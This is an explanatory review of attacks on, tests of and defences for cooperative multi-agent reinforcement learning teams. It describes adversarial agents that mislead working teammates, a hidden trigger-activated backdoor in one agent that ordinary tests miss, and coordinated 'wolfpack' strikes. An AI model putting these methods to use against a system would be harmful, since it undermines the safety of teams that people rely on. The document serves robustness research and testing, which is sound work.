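An agent that stops or hides mainly withholds its own contribution. A more capable adversarial agent can also make its teammates act badly, even though their programs and sensors work correctly. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; journal version in *Neural Networks*, November 2025) presents an attack designed to do this. The attack's name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means that a small group sways a larger one.

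The adversarial agent earns reward for harm to the team, plus a bonus for moving its teammates' next actions towards targets that would together hurt the team. A second learner finds these targets during training. The bonus has to reward only the agent's influence on its teammates. If it rewards any statistical link between their actions and the agent's, the agent can earn it by adapting to them, which makes their actions easier to predict without changing them. In tests, rewarding any such link often made the attack weaker than using no bonus.

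Li, Guo and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with MAPPO in six StarCraft tasks and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, in which separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot that has to move quickly in one direction. The attack did more damage than the four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks.

Replays of a battle between ten allied marines and eleven enemy marines show how the adversarial marine caused the damage. Its behaviour split its teammates into two groups, and one group met the whole enemy army while the other was still on its way. The marines also scattered their shots over many enemies instead of concentrating them on one at a time.

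A simplified calculation shows how scattered fire lets the enemy shoot more. Suppose ten marines face ten enemies, each enemy dies after ten hits, and no marine dies. If all the marines shoot at the same enemy, one enemy dies per volley and the enemies fire 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 shots. If each marine shoots at a different enemy, all ten enemies survive until the tenth volley and fire 100 shots. The marines fire equally often in both cases, so the difference comes only from their choice of targets.

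The attack also worked on physical robots. Ten small wheeled robots, called e-puck2s, had to gather in one place on an indoor floor, and one of them was adversarial. The adversary was trained in simulation and ran on the robot without further training. Li, Guo and colleagues ran each attack ten times. In their photographs of the final positions, the adversary had driven away under the competing attacks, while the other nine robots had gathered as usual. Under the researchers' own attack, one of the nine had joined the adversary instead of the main group.

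The damage was statistically significant but limited. The distance between all the robots was 5.43 higher on average than under the best competing attack. This measure includes the adversary's own distance from the others, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by misleading them. Eight robots still gathered, a much milder outcome than losing every StarCraft battle.

### How a fault spreads

Working teammates may fail because a fault puts them in situations they rarely saw in training. Lee and colleagues argue that this happens when coordination partly breaks down. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) likewise describes agents trained with a fixed group of partners as brittle. The results on 2s3z support this explanation. With one unit missing, the team trained with disrupted cooperation won 81.7% of battles, while teams trained with noisy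 observations or random actions won only about 3% and 2%. So it seems to matter which unfamiliar situations a team has practised, but the training methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't test unfamiliarity directly.

Faults also spread because agents' roles depend on one another, so an agent can do its part correctly and still achieve nothing if a partner doesn't do the matching part. The behaviour of the two remaining pursuers and of the marines arriving in separate groups fits this explanation. But these observations come from individual replays and don't show how much of the average loss this mechanism causes.

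Value estimates can make the problem worse, because they come from training with competent partners. At the crossing from the first section, suppose car A has learned that going earns 3 because car B always waits. Car B then develops a fault and goes half the time. Going now earns A an average of −3.5, while waiting would earn 1. But A's policy is fixed after training, so A keeps going unless it observes something that its policy responds to by waiting.

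Lin and colleagues note that QMIX's estimate of the team's value is unreliable when an agent misbehaves, because training assumes that every agent chooses its best action. Their experiment offers some support. When the Stalker took the actions that QMIX's team estimate rated worst, the team earned 10.58, more than the 9.39 it earned under the learned policy. The estimates were therefore a poor guide for an attacker trying to do the most harm, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the teammates' own mistakes.

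Shared parameters are another possible cause. Many teams use one neural network for all their agents, so a situation that misleads one agent may mislead the others too. Li and colleagues found that sharing often reduced robustness, although it helped in StarCraft and for agents with similar tasks. They suggest that a shared policy leads agents to expect their partners to behave as they do. But sharing also reduced performance without any disturbance, so part of the lower robustness may come from weaker teams. These results don't measure whether agents with shared parameters make the same errors at the same time, so that remains a conjecture.

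### Is a capable attacker inside the team realistic?

Many of these attacks require access that few outsiders would have. To distort the Stalker's observations, Lin and colleagues needed its network's parameters and control over its inputs throughout the battle. Li, Guo and colleagues consider this impractical for a system such as a self-driving car, where an attacker would have to obtain the network and alter the camera images at every step. Their own adversary does not need the teammates' parameters, but it has to train against the team in a simulator, with access to the full state and a reward for doing harm.

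Some attacks may need less access than earlier work assumed. *Constrained Black-box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* criticizes that work for assuming that adversaries can access policy weights or train substitute policies. It reports effective attacks across 22 environments by an adversary that can only collect and alter the observations of deployed agents.

An attacker also may not need to break into the team. A vehicle's owner can control how it behaves around others, and a shared computing system may accept machines from many participants. A hostile policy could even be present from the start. *BLAST* (2026) describes a backdoor in a single agent of a team, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The attack often succeeded against teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, but their performance without the trigger changed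 little, so ordinary performance tests could miss such an agent.

These worst-case results measure how much harm is possible, but they don't show how often attacks would occur. They are useful for testing a team before deployment even if nobody attacks it. Plain malfunctions are a better guide to expected losses. Mguni and colleagues point to stuck actuators and corrupted control modules, which can be catastrophic without any intent to mislead.

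The objection matters more for the robot experiment than for StarCraft. In StarCraft, the case for fragility hardly depends on a capable attacker, since a Stalker acting randomly already reduced the win rate to 3.4%. In the robot experiment, the case does depend on a capable attacker, because the other nine robots gathered normally when the adversary simply drove away.

Fujimoto and colleagues add that agents may need to treat a hostile partner differently from an unskilled one. Waiting for a slow robot may help the team finish its task, but it gives a hostile robot more time to do harm.

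## What do tests of trained teams show about where cooperation breaks?

Tests can find many of a trained team's weak points before deployment, but each kind of test finds only some of them. A team can fail from particular starting states even when every agent works as designed. In a large team, losing some agents reduces performance much more than losing others. A team that handles faulty actions well may still fail when its observations are wrong, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about another.

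### Starting states on which the agents disagree

The simplest way to look for coordination failures is to run the team from many random starting states and see which episodes go badly. But a well-trained team rarely fails, so most of these runs find nothing. Gross and colleagues propose a filter called DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), which picks out suspicious starting states before the episode runs. All the agents train on the same reward, so their estimates of the return from the same situation should be about the same. If the estimates differ widely, they may be based on different assumptions about how the other agents will behave.

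DisQ takes each agent's estimate for the action that this agent rates highest, $Q_i^{\max}$, and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left|\,Q_i^{\max}(o_i) - Q_j^{\max}(o_j)\,\right|$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes in state $s$. A state has a Q-value gap if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. For example, if one agent expects a return of 100 and its partner expects 20, $D(s)$ is 80, and with a threshold of 50 the tester would run the episode. If the partner expected 90, $D(s)$ would be 10 and the tester would skip it. Deciding takes one pass through each agent's neural network and no simulation. Gross and colleagues used 25 ordinary starting states to set $\lambda$ so that $D(s)$ exceeds it in about one state in ten.

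They tested DisQ in four simulated environments:

- Simple Spread: two to six agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding.
- Speaker Listener: one agent can't move but can tell the other which landmark to go to.
- Coin Collector: two agents gather coins on a grid.
- Knight Wizard Zombies: a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

In each environment, they trained one centralized team, with a shared Q-network, and one decentralized team of independent learners. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% that random testing produced for the same team. Random testing therefore finds about 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes by definition, or slightly more when many episodes tie at the threshold. The researchers also used a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that have led to the lowest rewards.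 The table gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed, with and without DisQ as a filter:

| | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker Listener, decentralized | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener, centralized | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralized | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, centralized | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
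| Coin Collector, decentralized | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralized | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

In decentralized Speaker Listener, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes (5%). Genetic search found 2,691 in the same number of episodes (11%). Adding the DisQ filter to genetic search roughly doubled that rate to 23%, with 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. The filter is therefore most useful when episodes are slow or computationally demanding to simulate. A tester who can run all 25,000 episodes finds more failures with genetic search alone.

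DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0% in Simple Spread with two agents. It didn't help in decentralized Coin Collector either, where starting positions also have little influence on the outcome. In centralized Simple Spread with three agents, DisQ was worse than random testing, because the starts it selected led to fewer failures. The task itself can't be the reason, since DisQ produced a higher failure rate than random testing on the same task with four and five agents.

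The filter also needs accurate value estimates. When Gross and colleagues applied it to a centralized two-agent team after 10 million of its 100 million training steps, only 2.7% of the selected episodes failed, about half the rate of random testing. DisQ clearly raised the failure rate again only when the team was fully trained.

Agents that agree at the start may disagree later. Of 5,000 episodes of decentralized Simple Spread with two agents, 291 failed. Of those failures, 65 began with a Q-value gap, 173 developed one later in the episode, and 53 never had one. An alarm triggered by any gap during an episode would have gone off in 238 of the failures, but also in 37.6% of the other episodes, so only about 12% of its alerts would have been correct. For the centralized team, the alarm would have been almost useless, because gaps appeared in 26.2% of failed episodes and 25.2% of the rest.

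### Does a gap mean that the agents miscoordinate?

A low reward alone doesn't prove that the agents clashed, so Gross and colleagues also looked for more direct signs of poor coordination. In decentralized Simple Spread with two agents, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. With centralized training, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. In both cases, collisions were more common in failed episodes, but most failed episodes had none.

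In Speaker Listener, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99% of failed episodes and 64% of the others, or about 66% of all episodes. The usual version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would end up nearest a wrong one two times in three. If the tested teams played that version, they had hardly learned to communicate. DisQ's best result would then come from a team whose cooperation was already broken, and would mainly show which starting conditions it does worst from.

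A gap between the agents' predicted returns may also mean only that the start is difficult. Agents observe different parts of a situation, so they can expect different returns without either being wrong. For example, a car that sees an obstacle ahead should expect a lower return than a partner that can't see it, and the episode may go badly even if the two cars coordinate perfectly. Running the starts with the lowest predicted returns, whether or not the agents disagree, would be one way to separate these explanations. Gross and colleagues compare DisQ only with random and genetic testing, so it is unclear how much the disagreement itself adds.

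One of their examples also suggests that disagreement isn't the whole problem. From a flagged start in Simple Spread, the two agents of a centralized team both predicted a return of about −40, and their estimates differed by only 4.5. The episode's total reward was −83. Discounting could explain part of the shortfall, because Q-values, unlike the episode total, give less weight to later penalties. Even so, both estimates seem to have been much too high, and the difference between them was small by comparison.

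DisQ only works if each agent has its own estimate of the team's return. MAPPO doesn't provide one because its critic, which the agents usually share, estimates the value of a state rather than of each agent's actions. DisQ probably doesn't work with VDN or QMIX either, although Gross and colleagues don't test them. In those methods, an agent's value is only one component of the team estimate, so the agents' values need not be equal.

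### The members a large team can least afford to lose

Lin and colleagues attacked one Stalker in a team of five, where a tester could easily try every member in turn. Testing every possible group of agents in a large team isn't feasible, because there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 agents out of 64, and training a worst-case policy for just one such group can take more than an hour.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for the group whose failure would cost the team most. They formulate the search as a problem with two levels:

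$$\min_{K}\,\Bigl[\,\min_{\hat\pi_K} J(\hat\pi_K,\, \pi_{-K})\Bigr]$$

The upper level chooses a group $K$ of a given size from the team. The lower level finds the policy $\hat\pi_K$ with which these agents most reduce the team's expected return $J$, while the others keep following their trained policies $\pi_{-K}$.

Ranking the agents by the damage each does alone wouldn't solve the upper level, because that damage can overlap. Suppose agents 1 and 2 would each disrupt the same ten deliveries, and agent 3 would disrupt six others. Agents 1 and 2 rank highest, but together they disrupt only ten deliveries, while agents 1 and 3 disrupt sixteen. Li and colleagues use this kind of overlap to prove that choosing the agents is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

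To avoid training an attacker for every candidate group, they estimate how much an attack would cost. They use a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of states and actions in the team instead of to every partner separately. At every step, the value estimate for agent $i$ then includes a penalty of

$$(\epsilon_i + \xi + \epsilon_i\,\xi)\;\lVert Q_i \rVert_q .$$

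Here $\epsilon_i$ is the share of agent $i$'s decisions that the attacker controls, and $\xi$ is the team average of $\epsilon_i$. The last factor measures the overall size of the agent's Q-values in normal operation, so an agent that could lose more return receives a larger penalty. If the attacker fully controls 8 of 64 agents, $\xi$ is 0.125, and the factor in brackets is 1.25 for a controlled agent and 0.125 for any other.

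The estimates require only recordings of normal operation, and Li and colleagues used 100 episodes. They then select agents one at a time. A greedy version adds the agent that most lowers the team's predicted value. Another version selects agents with Q-learning, which can take later choices into account. Finally, they train an attacker for the selected group and measure the damage.

Li and colleagues prove that splitting the problem in this way preserves the best solution. But the derivation keeps the Q-values fixed at their normal level, although an attack would also change the value of later steps. The penalty can also be too large. An agent whose actions are all equally good loses nothing whichever one it chooses, but it still receives a large penalty if its Q-values are high. Their direct comparison of the predicted damage with the results of real attacks is more reassuring than the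 proof. It found correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 in two environments.

They tested teams of 50 to 400 agents, with 4 to 200 of them under the attacker's control. In Battle, two armies of equal size fight on a grid. In Taxi, the agents control taxis that have to be where customers need them. The Vicsek model is a flock whose members follow fixed rules to align their directions. The researchers compared their method with random selection, with choosing the agents that can observe the most others, and with three more elaborate methods. In 17 of 18 settings, at least one of their two versions selected a more damaging group than all five alternatives. The table shows the team's reward in some of these settings, so lower numbers mean more damage:

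| | Agents controlled | Random choice | Best other method | Greedy version | Q-learning version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle, 64 agents | 8 | 298 | 295 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle, 64 agents | 16 | 97 | 81 | 72 | 78 |
| Battle, 144 agents | 18 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Battle, 144 agents | 36 | 250 | 131 | 86 | 86 |
| Taxi, 100 agents | 16 | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |
| Taxi, 100 agents | 36 | 884 | 794 | 770 | 652 |

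In the army of 64, the number of agents that fail matters much more than which ones fail. The team loses another 17 points if the 8 failing agents are chosen carefully instead of at random, but another 201 if 16 random agents fail instead of 8. Which agents fail matters more in the army of 144, where choosing 18 carefully instead of at random loses the team another 225 points, nearly half of the 480 it would lose if 18 more random agents failed.

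The comparison doesn't include the reward without an attack, so it shows which groups do more damage but not what share of normal performance the team loses. Taxi scores are comparable only within a row, because they are higher with 36 hijacked taxis than with 16, and one would expect them to be lower if the rows used the same scale.

### Why position matters

Li and colleagues also mapped the predicted loss for each agent. In Battle, the most important agents are on the side facing the enemy, where they fight more often. Agents in the middle of the crowd can observe many others but matter less, which explains why choosing the best-connected agents works poorly. In Taxi, the most important agents are near the centre, where most customers request rides.

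A hijacked agent also lowers the predicted value of certain teammates. In Battle, these are mainly agents in the same row, because the hijacked agent disrupts their joint attack. In Taxi, they are the taxis to the left of the hijacked one, because it blocks their way to the busy centre. These patterns come from value estimates rather than from separate attacks on each agent, but they fit the earlier evidence that a bad agent does some of its damage through teammates that work correctly.

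All agents in these tests share the same value function, so the differences between them reflect their situations. The method therefore finds vulnerable positions more than vulnerable machines. Routers and traffic signals stay in place, so an operator could protect or duplicate the most important ones. Among vehicles, the most important one may change from minute to minute, and the operator would have to repeat the search.

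This is feasible for the greedy version, which selected agents in less than a second in both armies once the value function was available. Learning that function takes about an hour but is needed only once per task. The Q-learning version takes longer. With 200 of 400 agents hijacked in the Vicsek model, the whole procedure, including training the attacker, took 9.8 hours, compared with 2.0 hours for random selection.

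An operator can use the method without access to the agents' policy parameters, but needs recordings of all their states and actions. Li and colleagues argue that this favours defenders, who can obtain such recordings more easily than attackers. The ranking is based on worst-case behaviour, so it doesn't show which agents are most likely to break down, or which would do the most damage by stopping.

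### One kind of error is a poor guide to another

In a 2025 study of robustness and resilience, Li and colleagues varied the kind of disturbance instead of searching for weak members. They used 18 tasks in four simulated environments, each built on real robots or real data. Six tasks involve two robotic hands, and six involve small swarms of quadrotors. Three involve traffic, with agents that control signals on a grid or vehicles in a line. In the last three, 6 to 38 agents regulate the voltage of a power network.

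Li and colleagues trained the teams with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO but designed for agents with different roles. They started from default settings and changed one of 15 training choices at a time, which gave 34 versions per task. They trained each version five times, for a total of 3,060 teams. They tested each team once under normal conditions, then measured its robustness and resilience separately under each of 13 disturbances, which makes 27 tests per team and 82,620 experiments in total.

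Twelve of the thirteen disturbances were errors in either observations or actions. These errors were random, chosen to do as much harm as possible at the current step, or generated by a learned attack on the whole episode, and each type affected either one agent or all of them. The thirteenth disturbance was a change in the environment.

Teams that performed well under normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient, but only when the disturbance was mild. This relationship weakened almost linearly as disturbances reduced performance more. The correlation between the drop in performance and the weakening of the relationship was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

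The correlation under mild disturbances is partly built into the measure of robustness, which is the reward a team earns while disturbed. If a disturbance doesn't change the reward, robustness equals normal performance, and the two correlate perfectly by definition. The more informative result is that normal performance predicts robustness poorly under severe disturbances, which are also the ones an operator most needs to prepare for.

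Robustness to errors in actions was also a poor predictor of robustness to errors in observations, and neither predicted much about robustness to changes in the environment. Teams that coped with small errors in all their agents didn't necessarily cope with a large error in one. Li and colleagues point out that existing adversarial training methods have shown the same weaknesses.

They describe these kinds of robustness as uncorrelated, but their tests show only that correlations are significantly lower between categories than within them, not that correlations between categories are zero. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the test of observation, action and environment errors seems to have counted every pair of disturbances twice. The 13 disturbances form 78 pairs, but the test's degrees of freedom imply 156 values. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for these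 three categories, where the difference was large. Any double counting would matter more for robustness to errors in one agent or in all, where the difference was only just significant.

MADDPG teams coped better with errors in actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with errors in observations. MADDPG's advantage is easy to explain, since it adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralized critic, but this is less convincing because MADDPG's critic also receives information from the whole team during training.

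Two replays of quadrotors show that a team can have either robustness or resilience without the other. In one task, two quadrotors reached their separate targets under normal conditions and recovered well from a disturbed position. But when their observations contained small misleading errors, they reached roughly the right area and then drifted away from their exact targets. In another task, they still reached a shared target when the researchers added more and larger obstacles. But after the disturbance ended, they started again from a position close to the target, nearer than they had usually started in training. One accelerated too quickly, overshot and had to turn back, and neither managed to hover steadily.

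### How much do training choices matter?

Li and colleagues found that training choices affected performance more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Several common training choices did not help on average.

Sharing one neural network among all agents often reduced normal performance, robustness and resilience. Agents that share a network need less training data, but they have more difficulty learning different roles. This is a drawback in the voltage and traffic tasks, where different locations need different strategies. Sharing helped when the agents were alike, so a designer might share parameters among identical robots but not among junctions with very different traffic.

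Teams usually did better on all three measures when the critic had a higher learning rate than the policies. This makes sense because the critic has to evaluate policies that keep changing, and a faster critic can update its estimates before the policies change much. Most existing programs set the two rates equal.

Early stopping also helped. Robustness and resilience can keep changing after normal performance has levelled off, so the last version of a team may not be the best. Li and colleagues tested each team at intervals during training and kept the version with the highest sum of the three scores. The selected version always scores at least as well as the last one on that sum, because the last version is also a candidate. The improvement is real if the team later faces the same disturbances, but the experiment doesn't show whether the selected version would also do better under disturbances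 not used to select it.

Some more technical choices had consistent effects as well:

- Leaky ReLU, a function applied inside the neural networks, did better than the more common ReLU. With ReLU, parts of a network can become inactive during training and then switch on unexpectedly when the inputs change.
- GAE and PopArt, two standard additions to PPO-based methods, made results worse on average. GAE combines estimates over several steps to judge how good an action was, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets. In further tests, both helped with simulated robots in Multi-Agent MuJoCo but made little difference in StarCraft.
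- More exploration during training helped MAPPO and HAPPO. For MADDPG, the effect depended on the task.

No policy learning rate, network size or discount factor was generally best, although each could matter a lot in a particular task.

Li and colleagues then selected the best combination of settings for each task. Compared with the defaults, this improved normal performance by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. When comparing individual training choices, Li and colleagues divide the change in reward by default training's gain over an untrained team. If the averages use the same scale, a team that earns 20 untrained, 100 with default settings and 142 after tuning has improved by 52.5%. Tasks in which default training gained little can then produce very large percentages, and Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values for this kind of reason.

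Robustness is measured here as the absolute reward a team earns when something goes wrong, so a tuned team can score higher on it and still lose more reward. For example, if tuning raises a team's normal reward from 100 to 150 and its reward when something goes wrong from 60 to 80, its robustness rises by a third, but its loss grows from 40 to 70.

The same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE, an existing method for making teams more robust. Normal performance rose by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0% compared with ERNIE under default settings. Li and colleagues had chosen the settings for teams without ERNIE, so the improvement isn't specific to the teams they tuned. The improvement also means that a new defence can look effective merely because its designers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

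These averages come from very different tasks, and Li and colleagues warn that the general trends may not hold in every case. A setting that helped robotic hands may not help traffic signals. Tuning for each task avoids this problem but requires many training runs and a simulator that reproduces the relevant disturbances. The full study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

The study also covers only policy-gradient methods, because many of the tasks require continuous control. It therefore doesn't show whether the same training choices would help VDN or QMIX teams, including the StarCraft teams that lost almost every battle after one unit failed. DisQ, by contrast, needs Q-values, which MAPPO and HAPPO don't provide. A tester can measure how disturbances affect a MAPPO team, but would need another way to find the starting states from which the team fails without them.

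## Does training with failing teammates make cooperation resilient?

Training with failing teammates usually helps a team cope with similar failures later. It can also make agents so cautious that they work less well with reliable partners, and it protects less well against failures unlike those in training. Many papers call the result resilience, but they mainly test robustness, because the bad teammate stays in the team, or keeps failing, until the episode ends.

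### The best policy depends on the expected fault

An attacker facing a fixed team looks for the behaviour that lowers the team's return $J$ the most. Adversarial training also adjusts the team, in search of the joint policy that does best against such an attacker:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i,\,\hat\pi_i}\; J(\hat\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})$$

This is the max-min objective. Its solution guarantees the team a minimum average return, whichever agent $i$ fails and whatever policy $\hat\pi_i$ it then follows. Learning algorithms only approximate this solution, since neither the team nor the attacker is sure to find its best policy.

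The guarantee can have a drawback, as a made-up example shows. Robots A and B work in a warehouse, and A has to choose its action before it can detect whether B is faulty. B helps to lift a heavy crate if it works properly, but may stop or push the crate over if it is faulty.

| | B lifts | B stops | B pushes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lifts the crate with B | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| A moves small parts alone | 6 | 5 | 2 |
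| A stays clear | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If B works properly, A should lift the crate. If B has stopped, A should move small parts. If B does the worst it can, A should stay clear, so staying clear is the max-min choice. But if A stays clear when B works properly, the team earns 3 instead of the 10 it could earn.

A's best action also depends on how often B fails. If B pushes with probability $p$ and otherwise lifts, lifting the crate earns $10-20p$, moving small parts earns $6-4p$ and staying clear earns 3. Lifting is best when $p$ is below 0.25, and moving small parts is best between 0.25 and 0.75. Training against a constant worst case, where B always pushes, teaches A to stay clear, which is best only when $p$ is above 0.75. Later methods mostly differ in how they choose faults that are harmful enough to learn from but don't teach agents to avoid each other.

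### Small errors by every partner

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3DDPG, an extension of MADDPG meant to stop agents from learning policies that work only with their training partners. Each agent trains as if all the others were acting to lower its return.

Finding the worst actions of all the others at every update would take far too long when actions are continuous. M3DDPG instead shifts each partner's action $a_j$ a little in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s value estimate fastest:

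$$\hat a_j = a_j - \alpha_j\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_j}$$

Suppose a partner brakes with a force of 0.5, and agent $i$'s value estimate rises by 2 for each extra unit of braking. With $\alpha_j = 0.05$, agent $i$ trains as if the partner had braked with a force of 0.4. The target for this estimate includes a similar shift at the next step, so the estimate allows for a series of such errors.

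The size of the shift, $\alpha_j$, is hard to set. The policy may be far from the max-min solution if $\alpha_j$ is too small, but if it is too large, the approximation no longer holds and the agents may fail to learn good policies.

M3DDPG outperformed the baseline methods in four games that mix cooperation and competition. This is better evidence about unfamiliar opponents than about failing teammates. A small shift in a teammate's actions is also more like a car braking imprecisely than one that has stopped. In a pursuit task where pursuers sometimes malfunctioned, Mguni and colleagues found that M3DDPG did worse than ordinary MADDPG trained with their own fault method, MARTA.

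### Hostile copies of the agents

A more direct approach is to train agents with bad teammates. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in a simulated factory. Four or eight agents travel along conveyor belts, visit machines to complete four tasks each, and then leave. They can block each other on the belts.

The ARTS method trains two versions of every agent, a protagonist that learns to maximize the team reward and an antagonist that learns to minimize it. Before each episode, ARTS replaces a fixed share of the protagonists, chosen at random, with antagonists. The protagonists can't tell which teammates are antagonists. With eight agents, ARTS needs only 16 policies to cover all 70 ways of choosing four antagonists.

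When 75% of the team was hostile, at most half of the protagonists trained without antagonists finished their tasks. But among independent Q-learners trained in eight-agent teams with 75% antagonists, more than 60% finished in tests where at least half the team was hostile.

However, the same Q-learners did rather poorly when fewer than half of their teammates were hostile. In the eight-agent factory, both these Q-learners and QMIX agents trained with 75% antagonists also finished less often when working with partners trained purely to cooperate. The antagonists had learned to approach other agents and block their way, so the protagonists had learned to avoid everyone. Like robot A staying clear of a working partner, they avoided the risk of cooperation but also lost its benefits.

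Training with a single protagonist and all other agents hostile was even less useful. These protagonists improved slightly faster than the others over the first 1,000 episodes, but their performance fell markedly after 3,000, and they did poorly in every test. However, the antagonists from one version of this training were useful for testing trained teams. In four-agent teams, they kept an average of 67% of the protagonists from finishing, across several kinds of trained team.

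Nobody knows in advance what share of a team will fail. RADAR, the method that Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) propose in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, therefore draws the share of antagonists at random in each phase of training. It updates the protagonists in one phase and the antagonists in the next. Each side has its own VDN-style sum of individual values, because a sum works with any number of agents. For a set $P$ of protagonists in a team of $N$, the sum has to match

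$$\sum_{i\in P} Q_i \approx \frac{|P|}{N}\,G ,$$

where $G$ is the protagonists' return. Each agent's value therefore stands for about $G/N$, however many antagonists take part.

The researchers tested RADAR in two predator-prey tasks and in factories with 4 and 16 agents. Each team worked with unfamiliar cooperative partners and with unfamiliar antagonists that made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the team. A team's worst-case score was its lowest result in these tests. RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four settings, and ordinary methods matched it in the fourth, the smaller predator-prey task.

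RADAR also lost little performance to over-caution. With unfamiliar cooperative partners, ordinary methods did only slightly better than RADAR in three settings, and RADAR did best in the 16-agent factory. Phan and colleagues attribute the small loss to the extra burden of training with antagonists. The sampling rule may also contribute because, as they describe it, it rounds the number of antagonists up, so a team practically never trains without one.

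RADAR's advantage may not extend to other kinds of failure, because the researchers also trained the test antagonists with versions of RADAR. No team had faced these antagonists before, but RADAR teams had practised against the same kind of opponent.

M3DDPG came last in all four settings. Phan and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that all other agents are hostile, which leaves an agent little to learn from when it can't solve the task alone. But M3DDPG relies on small changes to continuous actions, and their tasks use discrete actions such as moving north, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

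### Attackers with better aim

ROMANCE, a method from 2023, limits how often the attacker may strike in an episode. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes each strike as forcing one agent to take the action with the lowest value by that agent's own estimate. ROMANCE evolves a varied population of attackers that strike at different moments, so the team can't just adapt to one attacker's pattern.

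Attackers with fixed policies are part of the environment. The problem is then another Dec-POMDP, so an ordinary cooperative algorithm can train the team. Any convergence guarantee for that algorithm still holds, but only for those attackers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues object that earlier attacks usually hit one agent at a time and that successive strikes are unrelated, so the other agents can learn to compensate. In StarCraft, for example, they heal or shield the unit under attack. The Wolfpack attack instead strikes one randomly chosen agent and then, over the next few steps, the teammates most likely to help it.

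To find the likely helpers, the attacker first computes how much the initial strike lowers the team's estimated value. It then computes how learning from this loss would change each teammate's value estimates, and picks the teammates whose preferences among actions would change most. To decide when to start, the attacker compares 20 possible moments using a neural network that predicts how the battle will develop. It is more likely to start when the expected damage is greatest.

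Lee, Hwang and colleagues report that earlier robust methods were highly vulnerable to this attack and that training against it improved robustness to a wide range of attacks. A team that has learned to cover for one faulty member may therefore still fail when the members helping it also malfunction. This matters more when a software update or power failure affects several machines in turn than when a single robot breaks down.

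In their later interaction-breaking method, Lee and colleagues target the dependence between agents instead of the value of their actions. They repeatedly split the team into two groups and measure how much group 2's actions reveal about group 1's. The measure is mutual information $I$, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. For a given history, it has two parts:

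$$I(o'_1, a_1;\, a_2) = I(o'_1;\, a_2 \mid a_1) + I(a_1;\, a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two groups' actions, and $o'_1$ is what group 1 observes next. The first part is large when group 1 can see what group 2 does, and the second is large when the groups coordinate their actions. The attacker reduces the first part by setting the most revealing entries in group 1's observations to zero, and the second by changing actions.

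In one StarCraft example with one unit in group 1 and seven in group 2, the attacker blanked 35 entries. These matched the entries that described the teammates, although the attacker hadn't been told which those were. The scores for individual entries don't depend on how the units are grouped, so the attacker can reuse them for any grouping.

The evidence for this method is stronger because the researchers also tested a failure that was not part of the attack, a missing unit. Teams trained this way coped far better than ordinary ones, as the earlier results showed. But a missing unit may be less new to these teams than it seems. StarCraft observations normally show zeros for a teammate that is dead or out of sight, and the attack produces much the same observations.

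### MARTA: choosing when a teammate fails

MARTA learns which malfunctions are worth practising. Mguni and colleagues argue that a constant attacker makes agents overcautious and wastes training on faults that teach them little. Real faults are often rare, and they do more damage at some moments than at others. MARTA therefore adds two learners to an existing method such as QMIX or VDN. The Switcher decides when a fault occurs and which agent it affects, and the Adversary controls the faulty agent. Each training step works as follows:

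1. The cooperative agents choose their intended actions. The Adversary proposes a faulty action for each of them, either at random or so as to do as much harm as possible.
2. The Switcher sees the situation and these proposals. It either lets the team act normally or picks one agent to fail.
3. If it picks an agent, the Adversary's action replaces that agent's own. The others carry out their intended actions. A fault can continue for several steps.
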